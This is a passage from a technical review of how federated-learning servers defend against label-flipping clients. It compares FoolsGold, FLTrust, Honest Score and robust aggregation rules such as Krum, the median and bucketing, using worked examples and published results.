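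*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) introduces SybilWall, a version of FoolsGold for networks without a central server. Attackers who used fewer fake clients also had more success against SybilWall.

FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients. On a set of network-traffic records, it grouped an honest client with a lone attacker and reduced the honest client's weight. The client most at risk is one that holds the target class, since it trains the same output neuron in the same direction as the attackers. In the earlier example with 7s labelled as 1s, the update from the honest client with 1s was only 15 degrees from the attacker's at the two relevant neurons, a similarity of 0.97. Pardoning would lower that only to about 0.93, and the client would probably lose all its weight. The real similarity would be lower because the images differ. Pardoning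 did help in another attack on the network-traffic data, where the model made more errors without it, especially on the target class.

Honest clients can also send similar updates. Suppose two hospitals treat similar patients and their updates have a similarity of 0.7, while a third hospital's updates are unlike any other client's. The first two get an $\alpha$ of 0.3, which falls below the cut-off, so the server ignores both. If only those two treat a certain disease, the model can't learn it.

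Similarity does less harm when all honest clients share it. If every honest client has a similarity of 0.7 to another and the attackers have 0.95, rescaling restores the honest clients to full weight and gives the attackers a weight of 0.17, which the last step reduces to zero. This may explain why FoolsGold also worked on evenly distributed data. Fung and colleagues tested five attackers and ten honest clients on digits and faces, varying how evenly each group's data covered the classes. The attack success rate stayed below 1% in every case, but it doesn't measure whether some honest clients lost their weight.

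The main experiments compared single updates rather than sums over many rounds. A separate experiment tested the sums against attackers that mixed in some correctly labelled data and trained on one example at a time. Comparing sums stopped this attack, while comparing single updates did not. In a system with millions of phones, however, most may take part too rarely to build up a useful history.

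The number of comparisons is another obstacle at that scale. Werthenbach and Pouwelse confirmed that FoolsGold resists fake clients better than plain averaging on CIFAR-10, but they also found that its computing time grows with the square of the number of clients. A round with 50 clients requires 1,225 comparisons, and one with 5,000 requires about 12.5 million.

An attacker who writes its own updates can disguise the similarity between its fake clients, for example by adding random noise to one client's update and subtracting the same noise from another's, so that the noise cancels in the sum. Fung and colleagues found that this worked when the server compared all parameters, but not when it compared only the most important tenth of them or fewer. An attacker can also send poisoned updates only when its clients look sufficiently different. At the strictest setting they describe, this would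 take at least ten fake clients for each honest client holding the source class. Both methods require control over the updates themselves, so an attacker who only flips labels can't use them.

### FLTrust

FoolsGold has no independent evidence of what a good update looks like. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small, correctly labelled dataset, which they call root data. In each round, the server trains the current model on this data, just as a client would, to get a reference update $g_0$. It then gives client $i$, which sent the update $g_i$, the trust score

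$$s_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big)$$

A client whose update points more than 90 degrees away from the server's gets a score of zero. Without that floor, an opposing update would have a negative weight, so the server would add its reverse to the model. The server next rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted mean:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j} \sum_i s_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

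Rescaling helps against label flipping because false labels produce long updates once the model is mostly right. In an earlier example, one flipping client cancelled out nine honest ones because its gradient was nine times as long as each of theirs. If all the updates were rescaled to the same length, the honest clients would outweigh it nine to one even if all ten had the same trust score.

The server scores each client's update against its own but leaves its own out of the mean. Cao and colleagues found that including it could harm the model, because the root dataset is small and may not represent the clients' data, yet the server's update would always get the highest possible score.

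FLTrust was tested with fewer than 100 root examples on six datasets, against label flipping and several model-poisoning attacks. A digit classifier trained with it had an error rate of 4% under every attack, the same as with plain averaging and no attack. The rate was still 4% when 60% of clients were malicious and optimised their updates against FLTrust.

A hundred examples are easy to collect if people can label them by looking. Cao and colleagues suggest hiring workers to label digits, and report that Google has employees type on Gboard to create clean data. Root data is harder to get when labels require a specialist, or when the people producing it differ from the users, as technology company employees may type differently from the general public. FLTrust still works if the root data differs somewhat from the clients' data, but not if the difference is large. The number of classes also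 matters, since 100 examples include ten of each digit but only one of each class in a 100-class task.

### FLTrust in the sketch experiment

Perifanis and Pavlidis repeated their circle-to-donut attack with FLTrust in place of plain averaging. They took 1,000 root drawings, 100 per class, from the data used to train the starting model. A company that trains a model centrally before sending it to clients could do the same with almost no extra work.

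| Malicious clients | Their weight, plain averaging | Their weight, FLTrust | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 39.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

With three malicious clients, the attack success rate fell almost to its level without an attack, and accuracy rose from 96.48% to 97.64%. FLTrust did not measurably reduce accuracy when all clients were honest, and it made a run about 6% longer.

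No client received a trust score of zero in any round. With three malicious clients, the honest clients averaged 0.41 and the malicious ones 0.23, which correspond to angles of about 66 and 77 degrees from the server's update. The malicious clients had relabelled only their circles, so most of what they learned was still correct and agreed with the root data.

A modest change in weight was enough because it brought the three malicious clients' effective share of the circles below the one-half threshold. These clients held 64.3% of the circles. If their weight falls from 34.3% to 19.0% and the honest clients' weight rises from 65.7% to 81.0%, their effective share drops to about 45%. This estimate is rough because it assumes the change is spread evenly within each group and ignores the effect of rescaling. Part of the reduction in weight also came from FLTrust ignoring dataset size, which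 by itself would have lowered the three clients' weight to 30%.

When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust could only shift weight from one attacker to another. The attack success rate passed 80% in round 9 instead of round 7 and ended at the same level. Cao and colleagues prove that the parameters of FLTrust's model stay within a bounded distance of the best model's for any number of malicious clients. This is consistent with the result here, because a model within that distance can still misclassify every circle. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, a single local step, and the same distribution for the clients' data and the root data.

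The sketch experiment favoured FLTrust in several ways. Most importantly, clients trained only the output layer, where a flipped label is easiest to detect. The root drawings also came from the same source as the test drawings, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. Each result is from a single run.

FLTrust could have much more trouble with a large network trained in full. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* found honest and flipped updates only 0.41 degrees apart across the whole ResNet18 network. At that angle, their trust scores can't differ by more than 0.01, whatever the server's own update is. The updates also had almost the same length, so rescaling them wouldn't help. At the output layer, the angle was 69 degrees, so comparing only that layer, as FoolsGold does, should work better.

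### Honest Score for uneven data

FLTrust also gives more weight to clients whose data resembles the root data, whether or not their labels are correct. Li and colleagues tracked the weights in their experiment where five of 20 clients relabelled 5s as 8s. With evenly distributed data, the attackers' weight shrank until FLTrust excluded them at about round 90. With unevenly distributed data, each attacker still had 2% of the total weight after 100 rounds, and the honest groups received very unequal weights. An honest client with an unusual mix of digits may get a low score in every round, so the model learns little from it.

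Their alternative, Honest Score, tests the models on clean data one class at a time. The server measures the shared model's recall on each class and subtracts it from 1 to get the class's risk. It then measures the recall $a_{ic}$ of client $i$'s model on each class $c$ and computes

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_c a_{ic}\,(1 - r_c)$$

where $r_c$ is the shared model's recall. Only the clients with the highest scores enter the average, with equal weight.

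In Li and colleagues' example, the shared model has recalls of 24%, 55% and 57% on three classes, so the first class may be under attack. One client's model has recalls of 71%, 82% and 65%, and another's has 41%, 80% and 97%. Both average about 73%, but the first client gets a score of 1.19 and the second gets 1.09, because the second has a much lower recall on the first class.

On digits, with 90% of each client's data coming from a few favoured classes, the results under attack were:

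| Method | Accuracy | Recall on 5s | Recall on 8s | Recall on 9s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 65.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 65.7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 67.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| FLTrust | 72.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Honest Score | 88.3% | 66% | 87% | 88% |

Honest Score was the only method that preserved recall on the 5s, and it also preserved recall on the 8s and 9s. It remained effective with more attackers. On Fashion-MNIST, with slightly less uneven data and 35% of clients malicious, recall on the attacked class was 75% under Honest Score and 24% under FLTrust.

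The size of the gain on digits is harder to interpret. Honest Score's 88.3% is higher than the 84.5% plain averaging reached on even data without an attack. Both figures are low for handwritten digits, which suggests that 100 rounds weren't enough for the model to finish training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from faster learning, since the score selects clients that are good at what the model hasn't learned yet.

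A class that is hard to recognise can have a high risk without being under attack. In an attack-free run on evenly distributed data, a model trained with plain averaging recognised only 40% of the examples in one Fashion-MNIST class. That class would have a risk of 0.6, so an honest client with few examples of it would lose more of its score for that class than for an easier one.

Honest Score requires much more than FLTrust does. Its clean dataset must cover all classes evenly, and the one used was 5% as large as the training data, or about 3,000 labelled images for digit classification. A server with that many images could probably train a decent digit classifier without any clients. Honest Score also needs the share of clients that are malicious, which determines how many clients the server keeps. A real operator rarely knows this share, and would let attackers in if it guessed too low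 or exclude honest clients if it guessed too high.

### Checks by edge servers

In a hierarchical system, intermediate servers, called edge servers, can check the clients in their own group. *Edge-Assisted Label-Flipping Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2024) has these servers compare each client's recall on every class with their own model's recall. A client that relabels a class should show a large gap on that class alone. The paper reports more accurate detection and shorter delays than with checks at the central server.

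It tests two responses to a suspicious client. One discards the whole update. The other sets only the output-layer gradients for the flipped (source) class to zero, so the model can still learn from the client's other data. An honest client with labelling mistakes would then lose less of its update. But a flipped label changes the gradients at both the source and target neurons, so removing only the source class's gradients would still let the update push the model towards the target class.

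*Decentralized Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) checks both overall and per-class accuracy. Besides discarding updates, it tries subtracting, masking, clipping or reweighting the part of an update that belongs to the affected class.

To measure recall, an edge server needs labelled examples of every class at its own site. A hospital network could prepare such a set for each hospital. An operator with thousands of edge servers would more likely copy one set to all of them, and that set would fit some groups of clients better than others.

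### Comparing clients with their peers

When data is spread unevenly across clients, an honest update can temporarily make the shared model less accurate on clean test data. A rule that rejects every harmful update would therefore reject many honest clients. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (2026) instead compares each update's effect with those of the other updates in the same round.

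Earlier methods combine trust with filtering. FLGT (2025) derives a trust signal from similarities between last-layer updates, then rescales suspicious updates. FLAURA (2026) combines changing trust scores with a hard filter that excludes poisoned updates entirely. A third method relies on a few participants the server already trusts, which is plausible for a group of hospitals with contracts but less so for an app that anyone can install.

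In the new method, the server applies each update separately to the shared model and measures the change in accuracy, $g_i$, on 1,000 clean images. It then computes

$$z_i = \frac{g_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the median change in that round and $s$ measures the typical distance from the median. The server also scores the update's direction by its cosine similarity to the median update, and lowers that score if the update is unusually long. It rejects an update if $z_i$ is below −3.5 or the direction score is below 0.55. For an update of ordinary length, the second limit excludes anything more than about 84 degrees from the median update.

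Each client also has a running trust score. The effect of its updates on accuracy counts for 40% of the score, their direction and length together for 30%, the client's past consistency for 20% and its recent participation for 10%. The server uses these scores as weights in a trimmed mean of the updates it has accepted.

The experiments used handwritten digits and 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. Attackers changed every label to the next digit, so 3 became 4 and 9 became 0. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

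| Method | Dirichlet parameter 0.5 | Dirichlet parameter 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.8% (32.8) | 79.6% (17.0) |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% (28.3) | 89.4% (10.4) |
| Weighting by current accuracy effect | 98.4% (0.1) | 96.5% (1.5) |
| Weighting by running trust | 98.4% (0.1) | 96.4% (1.4) |
| Trust and rejection | 98.4% (0.2) | 95.3% (1.6) |

The two methods that weighted updates but never rejected them accepted every malicious update, yet they did as well as the full method on moderately uneven data and better on very uneven data. A very harmful update can get a weight close to zero, which protects the model about as well as rejecting it. Rejection also removed almost a quarter of honest updates on the very uneven data, and about 10% when nobody was attacking. Rejection may be most useful outside training, for instance if clients are paid for every update the server accepts.

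The median is a safe reference only while most clients in a round are honest. If ten of 50 clients are attackers and each round includes ten clients, attackers would make up at least half of the round in about 2% of rounds. The method would be less reliable with a higher fraction of attackers.

It also requires ten times as much clean data as FLTrust's smallest root sets, and the server has to test every update on all of it. A set of 1,000 labelled digit images is easy to obtain. The harder problem is that overall accuracy is a weak signal when the attacker flips only one class, a case the experiments didn't cover. Suppose the median change is zero and the typical distance $s$ is 3 percentage points because the honest clients' data is uneven. An update that reduced recall on one of ten classes to zero would lower accuracy by 10 points and get a $z_i$ of −3.3. It would pass the accuracy check,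 although its low score would still reduce its weight.

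## Robust aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean with a calculation that a few extreme updates can't move far. It doesn't require the server to decide which clients to trust. Researchers designed these rules for Byzantine clients, which may send any numbers and are therefore much stronger attackers than clients that only flip labels.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) showed why plain averaging fails against an attacker that can send any update. The attacker can make the mean of $n$ updates equal any vector $U$ by sending $nU$ minus the sum of the other updates. In the paper's model, the attacker knows every honest update and the server's rule, and its clients can cooperate. A label flipper has none of these advantages, because ordinary training determines what it sends. A rule that withstands any message therefore also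 withstands flipped labels, as long as the rule's other assumptions are true.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of clients is even. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, but it drops the $\beta$ largest and $\beta$ smallest values and averages the rest.

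Suppose ten clients hold similar data and each reports a gradient for the same parameter, such as the bias of the dog neuron. Nine honest clients report values from −0.34 to −0.26 in steps of 0.01, with an average of −0.30. The tenth has relabelled its dogs as cats and reports +0.70. The mean of all ten is −0.20, so one malicious client has weakened the average update towards "dog" by a third. The median is halfway between −0.30 and −0.29, or −0.295. Trimming one value from each end removes −0.34 and +0.70, and the remaining eight also average −0.295.

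Now suppose four malicious clients report +0.70 and six honest ones report −0.34 to −0.29. The mean is +0.09, which pushes the model away from "dog", while the median is still −0.295. Trimming one value at each end leaves three malicious values, and the trimmed mean is +0.07. To remove all four, the server has to trim four values at each end. That leaves only the middle two, so the trimmed mean equals the median. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports the same match between the two rules with four clients, where trimming one value at each end leaves the middle two.

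Both rules assume that honest values cluster around the right answer. For clients whose data comes from one distribution, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that the trimmed mean's error is of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious fraction, $m$ the number of clients and $n$ the number of examples each one holds. Adding clients shrinks the second term but not the first, so an attacker with a fixed fraction of the clients does a certain amount of harm however large the system is. The median's error has an extra term of $1/n$, but the proof for it needs weaker assumptions. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* points out that such formulas leave out constant factors, so an attack can raise a real model's error a great deal without contradicting them.

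### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates and keeps only one. With $n$ clients, of which the server assumes $f$ are malicious, it takes these steps:

1. For each update, it finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

If the server picked the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, without leaving out the farthest ones, two attackers could work together to get a harmful update chosen. One would send a vector so extreme that it pulled the average of all updates far from the honest ones. The other would send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance.

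In the example with one flipper, each update has seven neighbours. The honest values −0.31, −0.30 and −0.29 tie for the lowest score, 0.0044, while the flipper's score is 6.86.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum works if $2f + 2 < n$ and honest updates are independent and vary only slightly around the true gradient. With ten clients and one attacker, the typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length, and with 100 clients and 20 attackers, less than a thirty-sixth. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails and the variation among honest updates can hide malicious ones.

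Multi-Krum keeps several updates, so the server discards fewer honest ones. The original version runs Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until it has $m$ updates, and then averages them. A quicker version computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes how many neighbours count towards the score, which raises the number of attackers the rule can tolerate to just under half of the clients.

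### FABA

With FABA, the server averages all the updates, discards the one farthest from that average, and repeats this until it has discarded the assumed number of malicious updates. It then uses the average of the rest. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) applies the rule to false labels in networks without a central server, where each client combines its neighbours' updates. In the ten-client example, the first average is −0.20, the flipper's update is the farthest from it, and the remaining nine average exactly −0.30.

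*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) gives a condition under which FABA's next removal is sure to be malicious. Let $R$ be the largest distance between any honest update and the honest average, and let $\delta$ be the malicious share of the updates still in the pool. The average malicious update must be farther from the honest average than

$$\frac{R}{1 - 2\delta}$$

This distance is $1.25R$ when 10% of the updates are malicious and $2.5R$ when 30% are. The paper's guarantee for the whole rule holds only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

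### Norm bounding and centred clipping

Norm bounding and centred clipping keep every update but limit how much each one can contribute. For norm bounding, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) divides each update $\Delta_k$ by

$$\max\left(1, \frac{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}{M}\right)$$

before averaging, so that no update is longer than $M$. The paper uses the limit against backdoor attackers who multiply their updates to outweigh everyone else's. Against a label flipper, it helps only if false labels make an update unusually long. With a limit of 0.34 in the one-parameter example, the flipper's +0.70 becomes +0.34 and the mean is −0.236. That is closer to −0.30 than plain averaging gets, but the flipper still pulls in the wrong direction.

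Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, measure length from a moving centre instead of from zero. Starting from a guess $v$, usually the previous round's result, the server computes

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is client $i$'s update and $\tau$ is the clipping radius. If the guess is −0.30 and the radius is 0.10, the flipper can move the result by only 0.01, to −0.29. A poor guess costs time. Starting from zero, the server would have to repeat the calculation four times to reach −0.284. Their proof covers malicious fractions of up to 10%, with constants that the researchers didn't try to make tight.

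When the rule is combined with momentum, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. With the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9, this average covers roughly the last ten steps. Averaging partly cancels random differences between batches, but not a bias that an attacker repeats in every round. Flipped labels produce such a bias, so momentum should make them easier to tell from noise.

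### What the server has to know in advance

| Rule | Result in the ten-client example | What the server must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.20 | Nothing |
| Median | −0.295 | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean, one at each end | −0.295 | How many values to trim |
| Krum | −0.31, −0.30 or −0.29 | Number of attackers |
| Multi-Krum, five lowest scores | −0.30 | Number of attackers and of updates to keep |
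| FABA | −0.30 | Number of attackers |
| Norm bounding, limit 0.34 | −0.236 | Maximum length |
| Centred clipping, radius 0.10 | −0.29 | Radius and starting point |

Krum, Multi-Krum, FABA and the trimmed mean all need an estimate of the number of attackers. The trimmed mean needs it because the server must trim at least that many values at each end. The median needs no such estimate, which *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) lists as an advantage. The median also takes less computing time than Krum, since its time grows in proportion to the number of clients, while Krum's grows with the square of that number.

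The protection an aggregation rule provides depends on the number of attackers in each round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten at a time, rounds will include two attackers on average, but about 32% will include three or more. In those rounds, a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end would let at least one attacker's value through. Krum's guarantee against even one attacker requires at least five clients, so it doesn't cover a federation of four hospitals.

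### How a flipped update gets through

The one-parameter example makes every rule look more effective than it is because it shows only the part of the update where flipped labels are easiest to see. Krum, Multi-Krum, FABA and norm bounding evaluate the whole update, most of which looks ordinary. In the ResNet18 measurement described earlier, false labels hardly changed the length of the client's update, so no length limit could have caught them. The distance between the honest and flipped updates was about 2,500, less than 1% of either update's length. The output layer, where the two updates pointed in clearly different directions, contributed less than 0.2% of the squared distance.

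Honest clients' updates also differ from one another, and in the same study they overlapped with the malicious ones. When they overlap, neither Krum's scores nor FABA's condition is reliable.

The median and trimmed mean avoid this dilution, since they would treat a flipper's value at the dog neuron as an outlier regardless of the other 11 million parameters. They can also keep the rest of that client's update, including what it learned from correctly labelled images. But they depend on honest clients having similar values for each parameter, which is much less likely when some clients have many dog images and others have none. *AntiFLipper* summarizes earlier results as showing that both rules are moderately robust when data is spread evenly across clients and perform worse when it is not.

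### Label flipping as the baseline attack

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* used label flipping as a baseline for its own attacks on Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. Twenty of 100 clients flipped every label they held, using the paper's fixed rule. The data was moderately uneven, and every client took one training step in every round. The researchers gave the rules the true number of attackers as an input and averaged each result over 50 runs. The table gives error rates without an attack and with flipped labels.

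| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 14% → 13% | 12% → 13% | 13% → 15% |
| Digits, neural network | 11% → 10% | 6% → 7% | 6% → 16% |
| Clothing, neural network | 16% → 16% | 10% → 12% | 9% → 12% |
| Tissue images, neural network | 29% → 43% | 17% → 37% | 17% → 17% |
| Breast cancer records, neural network | 3% → 14% | 2% → 5% | 3% → 4% |

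The paper concludes that data poisoning has limited success against these rules. Most results in the table support this, but those for the tissue images don't, since the trimmed mean's error more than doubled. No rule was best in every test. The median was unaffected on the tissue images but did worst on digits with a neural network.

Part of the median's loss of accuracy on digits depended on when training stopped. When the server kept the most accurate model from any round instead of the last one, the median's error under attack was 6%, the same as with no attack. The researchers chose that model using the test data, so a real server would probably do slightly worse.

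Krum often had the highest error before any attack. On the tissue images, its error was 29%, compared with 9% for plain averaging. Krum uses a single client's model update in each round, and each client had only about 40 of the 4,000 training images, which probably explains the gap. The table has no results for plain averaging under label flipping, so it can't show how much the robust rules helped.

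*FedGreed* (2025) compared Krum and Multi-Krum with plain averaging in 18 settings without an attack. Krum was less accurate in every setting, by 6 to 66 percentage points. Multi-Krum was within 1.4 points of plain averaging in 17 settings, but in the other it reached only 50.4%, compared with 98.3% for plain averaging. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), label flipping on digits made the accuracy of both rules swing sharply from round to round. On digits and clothing, their average accuracy fell to nearly half of its level without an attack.

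*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) reports a test in which two classic rules, the trimmed mean and the median, gave no protection against label flipping. The attack raised the error rate from 8% to 31% under the trimmed mean and from 7% to 32% under the median, compared with 6% to 27% under plain averaging. Adding the paper's own method, FoundationFL, reduced the error under attack to 8% for the trimmed mean and 10% for the median.

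### Bucketing

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains why these rules fail when data differs across clients. Suppose an odd number of clients report values that alternate between +1 and −1. The true mean is close to zero, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1 because no client reports a value near zero. Similarly, when clients hold different classes, no single client represents them all, and a rule that returns a typical update ignores the others.

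Their remedy is to average clients in small random groups before applying the rule. In each round, the server:

1. shuffles the $n$ updates and divides them into buckets of $s$ updates each,
2. averages the updates in each bucket,
3. applies the median, Krum or another rule to the bucket averages.

With $s$ clients per bucket, the squared distance between the averages of two honest buckets is, on average, $1/s$ of that between the updates of two honest clients. However, one attacker contaminates a whole bucket. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, buckets of two produce 13 averages. Up to five of these are contaminated, so the malicious share can rise from 20% to 38%. Buckets of three produce only nine averages, so five contaminated ones would be a majority. The researchers found that buckets of two were usually enough.

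The first test had no attackers. Its digits were unevenly distributed across clients, and the most common digit was about 500 times as frequent as the rarest. The geometric median in the table is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

| Rule | Accuracy without bucketing | With buckets of two |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% |
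| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models trained with the first three rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. The test set had the same unequal mix of digits, so even a model that had not learned seven of the ten could score more than 80%.

They then ran five attacks, including label flipping, with five malicious clients out of 25. Each honest client held examples of only one or two digits. Bucketing improved almost every rule under almost every attack, and centred clipping came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, but its radius had to be chosen carefully. The researchers increased the radius along with the momentum, which worked at a momentum of 0.9 but failed under label flipping at 0.99.

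In a further experiment with 20 clients, the researchers recorded which update Krum selected. Without bucketing, it almost always selected one from a label flipper, although only two or three of the clients were malicious (the paper gives both numbers). This is probably because the researchers gave the malicious clients access to the whole training set. Their updates reflected all ten digits, while each honest client's update reflected only the digits it held. That would put the flippers' updates near the centre, and Krum favours central updates. With buckets of two or three, the selections were spread more evenly over the clients.

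Bucketing can't solve the problem completely. The same paper proves that on uneven data, every method has a worst-case error at least proportional to the fraction of malicious clients times the variance between honest clients' gradients. The server can't always distinguish an attacker's update from an unusual update sent by an honest client with rare data. The limit disappears if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, because honest updates then become more alike during training.

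### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Random buckets sometimes mix honest and malicious updates unfavourably. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) groups similar updates instead. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest neighbours, including itself, and then applies an ordinary robust rule to these averages.

In the ten-client example, the nine values nearest to each honest value, counting itself, are the nine honest ones, so all nine become their average, −0.30. The flipper's +0.70 is averaged with the eight honest values closest to it and becomes −0.18, so it would do far less harm even if the server kept it. The median of the ten new values is −0.30.

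The method needs the number of attackers and takes about as much computation as Krum. To measure a rule's worst case, the researchers use a number $\kappa$: the squared error of the result is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. Mixing first gives a new value of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

This bound can be lower than $\kappa$ only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious. The experiments used a higher fraction, four of 17, and mixing still helped a great deal. The data was handwritten digits, divided very unevenly (Dirichlet parameter 0.1). The table gives the highest accuracy reached in 800 training steps under label flipping, averaged over five runs.

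| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.8% | 56.2% | 93.1% |
| Median | 33.3% | 70.2% | 93.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 36.9% | 70.2% | 94.8% |
| Geometric median | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.2% |

Accuracy without malicious clients was 98.0%. Krum alone was only slightly more accurate than guessing among ten digits. Accuracy with the median and trimmed mean varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points. Mixing reduced these to 3 and 2 points. These are the best accuracies at any point in training, so the final models may have been less accurate.

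On CIFAR-10, with two malicious clients out of 17 and less uneven data, label flipping was a much weaker attack. Every combination reached a reasonable accuracy, though those with mixing learned faster than those with bucketing.

### The same rules under stronger attacks

A rule that withstands label flipping in a test can handle the updates that ordinary training on false labels produces, at the malicious fraction and data division tested. That result is poor evidence of how the rule would handle attackers who write their own updates. In the neural-network tests on digits in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Krum's error was 10% under label flipping and 77% under the paper's strongest model-poisoning attack. The trimmed mean's error was 7% and 23%, respectively.

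The rule that scores highest under label flipping isn't necessarily the most reliable. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, the geometric median with bucketing scored highest under label flipping, at 96.2%, but only 39.8% under an attack that hides small shifts within the normal variation between honest updates. The trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing scored slightly lower under label flipping but at least 79% under all five of their attacks. Similarly, in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, the trimmed mean with an add-on called GAS had an error of 6% under label flipping but 31% under an attack aimed at the trimmed mean.

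Robust aggregation rules can also fail to stop backdoors. In *LiBRA* (2026), the median and trimmed mean failed against both pixel triggers tested, with attack success rates between 86% and almost 100%. Testing overall accuracy wouldn't reveal such a backdoor.

Withstanding a flip of every label also does not show that a rule protects each class, because the benchmark tests here report overall accuracy or error, which can hide a large loss of recall on a single class.

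## When plain averaging does better

A robust rule ignores or weakens unusual updates, but when data is uneven across clients, many of those updates come from honest clients. Peng, Li, Vlaski and Ling argue in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that losing them can do more harm than the flipped labels would. Their error bounds favour plain averaging when clients hold very different classes and the attacker can change only labels.

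### How far updates can stray

Suppose all clients hold equal amounts of data and a fraction $\delta$ of them are malicious. Let $g_w$ be client $w$'s gradient and $\bar g$ the average over the honest clients, which is what the server wants to know. The analysis depends on two distances:

$$\xi = \max_{w\ \text{honest}} \lVert g_w - \bar g \rVert \qquad A = \max_{w\ \text{malicious}} \lVert g_w - \bar g \rVert$$

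$\xi$ grows as honest clients' data becomes more uneven, and $A$ is how far a flipped gradient can be from the honest mean. Both are the largest values over all possible model parameters.

If $\tilde g$ is the average malicious gradient, plain averaging gives $(1-\delta)\bar g + \delta \tilde g$. Its error is $\delta(\tilde g - \bar g)$, which is at most $\delta A$ long. A robust rule's error is at most $\rho\xi$ long, where $\rho$ depends on the rule and on $\delta$. This limit holds however extreme the malicious updates are, but it rises as honest clients differ more. If all honest clients send the same gradient, $\xi$ is zero and a robust rule returns exactly that gradient, while plain averaging can still be wrong by $\delta A$.

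Peng and colleagues prove that no rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when fewer than a third of clients are malicious. Plain averaging therefore has a better guarantee than any robust rule if $A$ is less than $\xi/(1-2\delta)$. That threshold is $1.25\xi$ when 10% of clients are malicious and $2.5\xi$ when 30% are.

### Why a flipped label has limited reach

In softmax regression, the gradient for one example is its features $a$ multiplied by the errors $p_i - y_i$. The absolute values of these errors add up to at most 2, so the gradient's norm is at most $2\lVert a \rVert$. Flipping a label doesn't change the features, so the same limit holds for flipped labels. A client's gradient is the average over its examples, so its norm can't exceed the limit for the example with the largest $\lVert a \rVert$.

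If no feature is negative, as with pixel brightness, the researchers derive another limit for $K$ classes:

$$A \le 2\sqrt{K}\,\max_w \lVert \bar a_w \rVert$$

where $\bar a_w$ is client $w$'s average feature vector. The same formula, taken over honest clients only, limits $\xi$. A shared upper limit doesn't make the two distances similar, though. On even data, $\xi$ can be close to zero while $A$ remains large.

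When each client holds one class, $\xi$ can't be small. Take a model whose weights are all zero, so that it gives every class a probability of $1/K$. At the neuron for the digit 3, the client with the 3s has a gradient of $-(1-1/K)$ times its average image. Every other client has a gradient of $+1/K$ times its own average image. The client with the 3s is therefore far from the honest mean, and with $R$ honest clients

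$$\xi \ge \Big(1-\frac{1}{R}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\max_{w\ \text{honest}} \lVert \bar a_w \rVert$$

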